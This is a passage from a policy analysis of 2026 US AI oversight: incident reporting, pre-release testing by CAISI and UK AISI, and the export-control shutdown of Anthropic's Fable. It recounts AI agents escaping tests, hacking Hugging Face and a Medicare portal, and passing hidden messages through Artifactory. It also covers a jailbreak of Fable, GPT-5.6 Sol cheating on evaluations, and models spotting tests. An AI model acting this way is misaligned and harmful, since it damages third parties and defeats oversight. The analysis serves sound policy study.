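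CSET's plan would reach compulsory reporting more slowly. A working group of agencies experienced in managing risk would first agree on what counts as an incident, then build and test a common system for collecting reports. Congress would then make reporting mandatory for AI harms and near misses above a certain threshold, and agencies might revise the rules about every six months. This should produce better forms and fewer pointless reports, but the government would depend on voluntary reports while the working group settled its definitions. Ortega's approach could start sooner, but he limits it to systems that a developer has released to the public. He notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, a possibility that the events of 2026 made the most important question about his scheme.

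### Who knew about Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The table sets out who learned what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents take over two Hugging Face user accounts and send unusual files to its servers | Apparently nobody |
| 26 May | Models under test reach the open internet | An internal OpenAI team |
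| About 9 July | An agent tries to break out of its test environment | Apparently nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, but not who was responsible |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes an account of the attack and says that it has told law enforcement | The public, but not who was responsible |
| Between 16 and 20 July | OpenAI realises that its own agents did it | OpenAI, which contacts the US government |
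| About 20 July | The two companies discuss the attack for the first time | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report that describes warning signs in May | The public |

Much of the July chronology comes from Satter, Seetharaman and Cai's *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, which relies partly on unnamed sources. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the reporters that their account contained several inaccuracies but did not say what they were. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, also puts the gap between the break-in and OpenAI's confirmation at about ten days. OpenAI has said it communicated with law enforcement and other authorities and was open with them about its findings (Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*).

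Existing channels alerted the government to the attack before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face had already gone to the police when it published *Security incident disclosure* (2026), three days after the attack ended. But Hugging Face could not identify the attacker, and OpenAI, the only company that could have, had not noticed the attack.

The warnings in May are more troubling for supporters of voluntary sharing. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an internal team spotted models using a software flaw to reach the internet more than six weeks before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were also using Artifactory, a store for software packages, to pass messages to each other that month, and in early July they compromised it and caused an outage. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some of these signals could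 have led it to respond earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings. The company's staff had information that would have mattered to CAISI, Hugging Face and other developers running similar tests, but apparently did not recognise its importance.

OpenAI eventually published a great deal, including a 37-page technical account. It also invited two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the attack, and they produced a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their assignment therefore excluded the missed warnings of May, and the public had to rely on OpenAI for information about those.

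Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, later uncovered the activity of 13 May. He and others read it as an attempt to probe Hugging Face's network, though they found no evidence that it had succeeded. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that OpenAI had already disclosed part of this event, the theft of a user's credential. OpenAI said it had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings. It acknowledged some other incidents involving its agents only after third parties had made them public.

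After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had left test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations. This roughly fits the theory of unravelling, because once everyone knew that such escapes happened, people had more reason to be suspicious of a developer that stayed silent. One example proves little, and Anthropic may have had other reasons to come forward. If publicity did prompt the disclosure, it did so only after a serious attack.

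### The Medicare portal

In the other case, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI became aware of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, between 72 and 101 days after the agents gained access.

For more than a month, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done. After it found out, it took somewhere between ten and forty days to tell the government. A company may need some of that time to confirm that its agents were responsible and to find out what they touched. But even an incomplete warning is useful to a government that runs a health portal, because it can close accounts and check its logs while the company investigates.

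### What a duty to report would have changed

A 24-hour reporting rule would have made the clearest difference in the Medicare case, provided that it covered internal agents and required the developer to notify the victim. It would have cut the second part of the delay from between ten and forty days to one day. If the rule had only required OpenAI to tell an American agency, Australia would still have depended on that agency to pass on the report. The network of AI institutes may be a poor route for this, because Thurnherr thinks its members should not share detailed reports of cyber incidents there by default. Telling the affected government directly would be safer and faster.

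The same rule would have saved less time in July. OpenAI realised it was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement on the 16th, and the companies spoke about four days later. Hugging Face had already contained the attack by then. With the rule, it would have learned a few days sooner whose agents had been inside its systems, which could have helped it work out what to repair, but the break-in would still have happened.

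A much better opportunity to alert the government came on 26 May, when a team saw models escape from internal tests and reach the internet. If the rule had covered such escapes, the team would have had to report this one by the next day, 45 days before the break-in began. Ortega's proposal as written might not have applied, because the unreleased model carried out most of the attack. Lawyers could have disputed this, because another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public by the time of the attack. A law that covered every frontier model, released or not, would have left less room for dispute.

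We cannot know whether a report in May would have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff had the facts and the company did not stop the tests, so an official reading a one-page summary might also have missed their significance. But an agency that received reports from several developers could have seen a pattern that no single company could see, and it could have warned Hugging Face. CSET's suggestion that agencies decide in advance how to follow up a report would matter as much here as the deadline. A duty to report would also have changed the later investigation. Under the powers that Ortega describes, an agency could have examined the events of May without asking OpenAI to choose which dates to cover.

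A reporting rule could not have revealed the probing of 13 May on time, because nobody seems to have noticed it. A rule might even make companies less likely to notice such incidents. If the deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company has a reason not to look very hard, because watching its agents closely will give it more to report. California and the European Union already require developers to report some serious incidents, and Congress may follow. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus that will promote legislation on AI safety and on responding quickly to AI security incidents (Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). If they write a reporting duty, they should also require developers to monitor their agents during internal tests and keep the logs, so that a company can't avoid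 reporting incidents by not looking for them.

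## Can testing find a dangerous capability before release?

Pre-deployment evaluation is supposed to warn officials about a dangerous model while the developer can still repair a safeguard or hold the model back. Incident reports reach them only after a model has done something it shouldn't have. Evaluators can fail to give that early warning because they never see the dangerous model or because they misjudge what it can do.

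### From access to feedback

CAISI tests models under agreements with five developers. It renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

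An evaluation begins when the developer gives the centre access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and may add filters that block whatever gets through. If evaluators tested only that version, they could learn from a refusal that the safeguards had worked once, but not what the model could do without them. That matters because a determined user may find wording that gets past the safeguards, and someone who steals the weights can remove them. Evaluators can test the finished version separately to see how well its safeguards work.

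The evaluators then have to turn a worry into a task they can score. "Could this model help hackers?" is too vague, so they might put the model inside a copy of a company's network and tell it to reach a protected database. They choose which tools the model gets, how long it may work and how many times it may try, and each choice affects the score. A model that fails when it can only write text may succeed once it can run commands and keep notes. Biology is harder to test, because nobody can responsibly let a model guide a volunteer through making a pathogen. Evaluators have to use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks instead, and judge how well the results predict whether the model could help someone make a real one.

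Specialists from other agencies can help with that judgement. CAISI brings them together in the TRAINS Taskforce, and its agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Finally, the centre tells the developer what it found. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to change and whether to delay the release. CAISI can also keep testing after release, when users may have found new ways to draw out the model's abilities.

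The 40 evaluations are good evidence that developers will hand over unreleased models without a law requiring it. They are much weaker evidence that the testing works, because NIST did not say in its announcement how many evaluations found a dangerous capability or what any developer did about it.

### A classified benchmark for hacking

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 created a second route into government testing, led by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only among those they consult. The order's text in the Federal Register sets out the following procedure.

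1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities and decide how high a model must score to count as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government has to protect the developer's trade secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.
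4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered only a week would still meet the scheme's terms. The period comes before the model goes to trusted partners, which may be well before its public release. If officials find something serious, there may therefore be more than a month to deal with it before release.

The order explicitly bars compulsory licensing, so officials can't interpret the scheme as giving them a veto. Congress could still create one, and officials keep the powers they have under other laws.

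Keeping the benchmark secret denies attackers a list of useful skills. It also makes the questions less likely to end up in a model's training data, where the model could memorise the answers and score well for that reason. But outside researchers can't check whether a secret benchmark measures anything useful. The order allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the agencies.

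### The framework nobody outside can read

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. A White House official told Semafor that they had finished on time, by 1 August. Several companies the framework is meant for, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, had not seen any details when they went to a briefing three days later. Semafor reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way.

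The White House had no plans to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended the briefing. Some attendees told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that they had received little guidance on how the reviews would work. Others said this was natural for a framework that would change along with the technology. Defenders of the secrecy gave the same reason and also cited national security.

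Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that the government might have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Officials could publish the deadlines, the grounds for appeal and the protections for trade secrets without helping hackers. Secrecy may also discourage companies from taking part. As Semafor pointed out, a company that wasn't at the briefing would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose rules it had never read.

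The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, although officials said they might include them later. Testing before release matters most for these models, because their developers can't withdraw them afterwards. The exemption has some logic, since a scheme built around early access for chosen partners suits developers that control who uses their models. Chinese developers of open-weight models would also be unlikely to volunteer. But American companies publish weights too, and Nvidia, one of the largest to do so, attended the briefing.

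CAISI can download an open-weight model after its release and test it without anyone's permission. It has published a comparison of leading American models and those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Defenders can learn from such a test what to prepare for, but it comes too late to keep the model from attackers.

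### Thirty-two steps through a simulated network

The clearest public evidence that testing can find a dangerous capability comes from UK AISI. It built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control of it. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

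This result is a much more useful warning than an exam score because it describes something an attacker would want to do. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result shows that Mythos could sometimes take over a poorly defended network on its own, but not how it would do against a bank with a good security team.

Counting steps as well as complete attacks helps evaluators notice a dangerous capability developing. Suppose a model has the same chance *s* of completing each step and one failure ends the attempt. Its chance of finishing all 32 steps is then *s*<sup>32</sup>, which is 3% when *s* is 90%, 19% when *s* is 95%, and 52% when *s* is 98%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry, but a modest improvement in reliability can still turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does. An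 evaluator who recorded only complete attacks might have nothing to report until the next model succeeded.

Ten attempts are also a small sample. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using a 95% confidence interval. Even a 7% rate is alarming if an attacker can easily try again, so three successes are enough for a warning. The small sample is a much bigger problem when every attempt fails. If a model could complete an attack in one attempt out of 20, evaluators who ran ten attempts would see no successes about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.6). An attacker who ran 100 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Evaluators would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

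Tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than at showing that it lacks one. More attempts to find the capability make a negative result more reliable, but they take money and computing time, and the evaluators may have only a few weeks.

### Dangers outside the test

A model can also be dangerous in a way that nobody tests for. The June order defines a covered frontier model by its cyber capabilities alone. A model mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen would not meet the definition. CAISI's agreements partly fill this gap, since the centre also works on biological and chemical risks. But those evaluations don't lead to an NSA designation, so the order's 30-day access and its process for choosing trusted partners would not apply.

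Models that a company uses only internally are harder for officials to examine. The order lets a developer ask about a model under development, so officials could examine one that the company never plans to sell. But the developer has to ask first, and it has little occasion to do so because the scheme covers the period before a planned release.

According to Forlini, the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Within days, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were attacking Hugging Face. Even a careful evaluation of GPT-5.6 alone would not have covered how OpenAI ran its agents or the weaknesses in the environment meant to contain them.

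Testing can itself cause harm, since OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber test when they escaped. Evaluators have to encourage a model to break into computers to find out whether it can, often with its safeguards off. NIST, the NSA and CISA have since issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before restarting them, and notify the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This sensible advice applies equally to government evaluators, who may be running the same models with the same safeguards removed.

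### Eleven hours or 270

Even a model that evaluators have examined closely can be hard to score. METR, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, gives models tasks that it has timed skilled people doing, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, exploiting the test to pass without doing the task as intended. METR's estimate for the model was about 11 hours if it counted those attempts as failures, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

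The lower figure is about a day and a half of work, and the higher one is nearly seven working weeks. Neither way of scoring is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but finding a way round the rules is what a hacker does, and the lower figure doesn't count it. If a law required extra safeguards for any model above 40 hours, whether they applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how testers scored cheating, and most legislators would never hear about that choice.

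Models can also recognise some tests as tests, so their behaviour in an evaluation may differ from their behaviour afterwards.

Agents are also hard to test because, as Kapoor described, a correct result can hide mistakes. The Associated Press reports that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. UK AISI's simulated network partly avoids the problem of hidden mistakes because its designers know each step and can check whether the model completed it. Evaluators have no list of steps to check for loss of control, where the worry is that a model will do something nobody thought of.

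### Two institutes with no power to compel

Better measurement requires skilled people, computing power and time, and CAISI has much less money for these than UK AISI. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the budget at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. By the higher figure, UK AISI has almost six times as much money as CAISI. It also has more than three times as many staff, although Britain has far fewer frontier developers to watch.

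Neither body can order a developer to do anything. CAISI's position is weaker still because Congress has never formally authorised it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The Commerce Department set it up under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and an administration could close it without asking Congress.

The Trump administration has kept the centre but repeatedly disrupted it. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In May the Commerce Department took the details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI off its website. According to Transformer, the centre played only a minor part in the government's decision to restrict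 Mythos and Fable.

In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In August members of Congress began asking why, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre still wasn't publishing its research. By then officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope this will bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. As long as the findings stay secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened.

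UK AISI publishes results such as those from the 32-step attack, and developers publicly acknowledge its work. Transformer notes that OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. That comparison may be unfair to CAISI, whose most important findings could be classified. But UK AISI has clearly become useful to American companies that have no legal duty to deal with it. Within the British government, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

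This is some of the best evidence for the light-touch view. A government can build a testing body that finds real flaws and that developers cooperate with voluntarily. It is also evidence against the American approach. The American centre is near the companies and, according to Transformer, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, yet the administration has given it little money and an uncertain role.

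### Two bills to make CAISI permanent

Members of both parties have tried to strengthen the centre's position. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, would establish it in law within NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the centre offer voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified testing, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The centre's director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send findings directly to the National Security Council, which might make it harder to leave the centre out of the next major decision.

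The bill gives the centre no power to regulate. It would also prevent any federal, state or local government from regulating a developer's related activities using information the developer had supplied to the centre. This is meant to encourage candour, and it probably would. But if a developer's own records, handed over for a test, revealed a serious danger, a regulator might have to prove the danger from other sources before it could act. The bill doesn't make clear whether the protection also covers results the centre produces itself. The director could publish evaluations, but not information from a developer that withheld its consent.

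The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but Congress would still have to provide the money separately. Obernolte called the amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts hired under its special pay rules. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

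The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which has support from two senators of each party, would have the centre assess AI systems using public or voluntarily provided information and develop voluntary standards for testing them. It gives the centre no new enforcement power either. Under its confidentiality clause, only the centre and the developer would have access to material that the developer marked confidential, while other agencies could receive combined data with identifying details removed. If officials read that clause strictly, weapons specialists from other agencies might be unable to see the results they were supposed to interpret.

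The House bill makes evaluation the centre's first priority, while the Senate bill leans towards standards. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, supports making the centre permanent but wants it to concentrate on standards, because he thinks that is what NIST does well (quoted in MeriTalk). Standards would help companies and other agencies run better tests of their own, but the government wouldn't learn from them what a particular unreleased model can do.

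Neither bill has become law. The House Science Committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill on 25 June, but it had not reached the House floor by mid-September, when he suggested combining it with related bills for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate bill went to the Commerce Committee in February. MeriTalk reports that an earlier version cleared that committee by voice vote in 2024 but got no further. Both bills will lapse unless they pass before the new Congress meets in January.

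Democrats will then control both chambers. A bipartisan idea could still pass, but the partnership behind the House package is under strain. Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking the FRONTIER Act, a companion bill on frontier safety, and may proceed without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### What a legal duty would change

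Passing either bill would give CAISI more security, but developers could still refuse to have a model tested. A law could make testing compulsory and require developers to provide a version of the model without safeguards, which they now do by choice. It could also apply from the first time a company used a model internally, so officials would not have to wait for a planned release.

Some gaps in scope could be closed without a new law. The president could extend the June order to biological weapons, and the agencies could bring open-weight models into the framework. Those changes would reach only developers that volunteer, and reaching the rest would take a statute. A compulsory scheme can also have gaps. The American AI Security Act would cover chemical, biological and radiological risks as well as cyber, but it still ties review to deployment.

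A legal duty to give evaluators access to models would not improve the tests themselves. Evaluators who could demand access to GPT-5.6 Sol would still have to decide how to score its cheating, and they would learn no more from ten attempts than they do now. The duty could make measurement worse if evaluators had to test many more models without more staff. They might also lose the help of developers' engineers, who know how to get the best performance out of their own models, because companies that now help voluntarily might do only what the law required.

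A dangerous test result is stronger evidence than a safe one, because tests can miss dangerous capabilities. If a model takes over a simulated network in three of ten attempts, officials have solid grounds to demand better safeguards, but ten failed attempts give them much weaker grounds to call it safe. A rule that lets a developer release any model that passes a test therefore relies on the weaker evidence, and it gives the developer an official finding to cite if something goes wrong. A rule that requires specific precautions after a dangerous result relies on the stronger evidence, although it would still miss the dangers that the tests miss.

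Some of the most useful improvements need no new powers over developers. CAISI could run 59 attempts instead of ten and add defenders to its simulated networks, which would mostly take money. It could also publish results that would not help attackers, if the White House allowed it.

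## Can oversight under existing law make a developer act on a warning?

CAISI can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but the developer decides how to respond. If the developer wants to carry on, another part of the American government has to stop it, using a power that Congress created for a different purpose. Supporters of the light-touch package think such powers are enough. In June 2026 the government used one against Anthropic, and the company took two leading models offline within five hours of receiving the order.

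### Powers that already exist

Export controls work fastest. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. It normally does this by public rule, but it can also send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement immediately. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. A company that ignores one risks civil and criminal penalties.

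The government can also stop buying from a company. Early in 2026 the Defense Department wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, no American business had received that label before, and it kept defence contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. Anthropic went to court. The government was punishing a developer for insisting on a restriction, so the case is poor evidence that officials will use their buying power to make models safer.

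Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can demand documents from companies and act against those that deceive their customers. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. This power is most useful against a developer that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have, and is harder to use if the developer promises nothing. An investigation can also easily take longer than the time a model is on the market.

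Prosecutors can charge people who use AI to commit crimes. The June order makes such cases a priority, expressly including those against people who use AI agents to get data unlawfully. The law firm Ropes & Gray advises companies to check whether their own agents could expose them to such charges, though it notes that the Supreme Court narrowed the main computer-crime statute in 2021. But criminal law punishes something that has already happened, so prosecutors have nobody to charge if an evaluator warns that a model could help a hacker and no hacker has used it yet.

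Congress can summon executives and subpoena records. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. A committee may reveal facts that a company would rather keep private, but it can't order the company to withdraw a model.

Public pressure works through customers, employees and investors, and is strongest when a company needs something from them. Anthropic, valued at $965 billion in May, had filed to go public. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could hinder the offering, as could the fear that officials might switch off Anthropic's models at will.

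### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that used it to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

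Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower jailbreak and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day, Herrera and Nolan report. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

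The two sides disagree about what happened next. Officials told Politico they had spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused (Fortune (2026)). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government had called at 1 p.m. on Friday, given the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat.

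Nobody disputes the order itself. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

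The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier version of Mythos, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China, and that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports that officials feared China had got hold of Mythos. If that was the real concern, a better filter on Fable would have done little to address it.

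### A power that Congress may not have granted

Export law clearly covers a company that ships software overseas, but Fable's users never received the software. They typed a question, Anthropic's computers in the United States ran the model, and the answer came back over the internet. Commerce relied on the "deemed export" concept, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country counts as sending it to that person's home country.

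Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce's order stretches the law considerably. A deemed export requires a "release" of the technology, and Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access doesn't count as a release if it reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Fable's users can't see its weights or its code. The regulations even exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce also cited a provision on military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied its order to people from everywhere else too.

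The government's best reply is that foreigners can copy a model's abilities by using it. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. Rozenshtein (2026) offers another argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone carry out a cyberattack. He finds the legal basis plausible but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners who use American technology remotely, which suggests that existing law doesn't clearly cover them.

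A legal technology company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The legal doubt made little difference to Anthropic, because it couldn't leave its best products in dispute for months while it prepared to sell shares. A power of uncertain legality can work well against a company that has a lot to lose. A developer with less at stake, or more willing to litigate, might have kept its model running and challenged the order in court, and the government might have lost.

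The power also has limits that no judge could remove. Export controls don't work on open-weight models, because nobody can recall them. R Street Institute goes further and argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, but the shutdown showed that they can also work on a model like Fable, which runs on computers its developer controls. A licence requirement would also do little about a dangerous model that a company used only in the United States, with American staff.

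### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Sacks described this as enabling a cyber weapon. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could write the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own smaller models.

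Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. The public evidence suggests that the jailbreak gave hackers little they couldn't already get, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic's side. Anthropic showed Moussouris the report and ran the tests of other models itself, and the government has not published its evidence.

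### Who decided, and how it ended

Lutnick signed the order, but Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Sacks, Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and several business leaders. CAISI, the office in Lutnick's department that the government had set up to judge such questions, seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. Its head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Neither the test nor the briefing appears to have made much difference.

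CAISI had a larger role after the shutdown. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, and the company and the government worked on a new classifier, a small AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the new classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If so, the government's own experts thought Fable was already well protected before the shutdown.

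Commerce restored access in stages. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned to the public on 1 July.

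In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on procedures for future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW describes. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with help from its engineers and computing power for government tests. Many of these promises resemble duties that supporters of binding rules want Congress to impose on every developer, but Anthropic accepted them in a private settlement that did not bind its competitors.

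The episode shows that existing law can make a developer withdraw a model within hours, even if the developer thinks the warning is mistaken. Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable, so persuasion alone had not been enough. But the problem officials acted on may have been minor. They had no comparable power ready in May, when OpenAI's agents were getting out of their test environments, because nobody had told them about the escapes.

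### GPT-5.6 waits its turn

OpenAI had a new model ready while Fable was still offline. On 24 June Sam Altman told his staff that the government had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. Mint's *US grows anxious over AI, orders Sam Altman to delay GPT 5.6* reports, citing Bloomberg, that about 20 would take part. Altman wrote in a memo that officials would approve access "customer by customer". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Lutnick called Altman after OpenAI had described its plans to senior officials and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed.

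OpenAI began the limited release to its first partners on 26 June. It said publicly that it was acting at the government's request, and Fortune (2026) noted that the company presented the arrangement as voluntary. Commerce approved a wider release after more testing, according to Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay*, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A White House official disputed the word "approval", saying that OpenAI had not needed permission, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

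The official was legally right, because no statute required OpenAI to wait. But the government had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, and Altman told employees that they would have to work with the administration's views on safety even when they disagreed. Fear does not explain all of this, since a source told Axios that OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the order against Anthropic (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Still, the order would have made the government's request hard to refuse.

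The comparison gives some support to the light-touch package. OpenAI lost 13 days and kept its first customers, while Anthropic had to cut off everyone without warning. Officials who look at a model early can ask for small changes before the developer has promised the product to millions of people. But the review was narrow, because a list of approved customers could not affect OpenAI's own tests. The attack on Hugging Face came from those tests two days after the public release.

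### Rules or discretion

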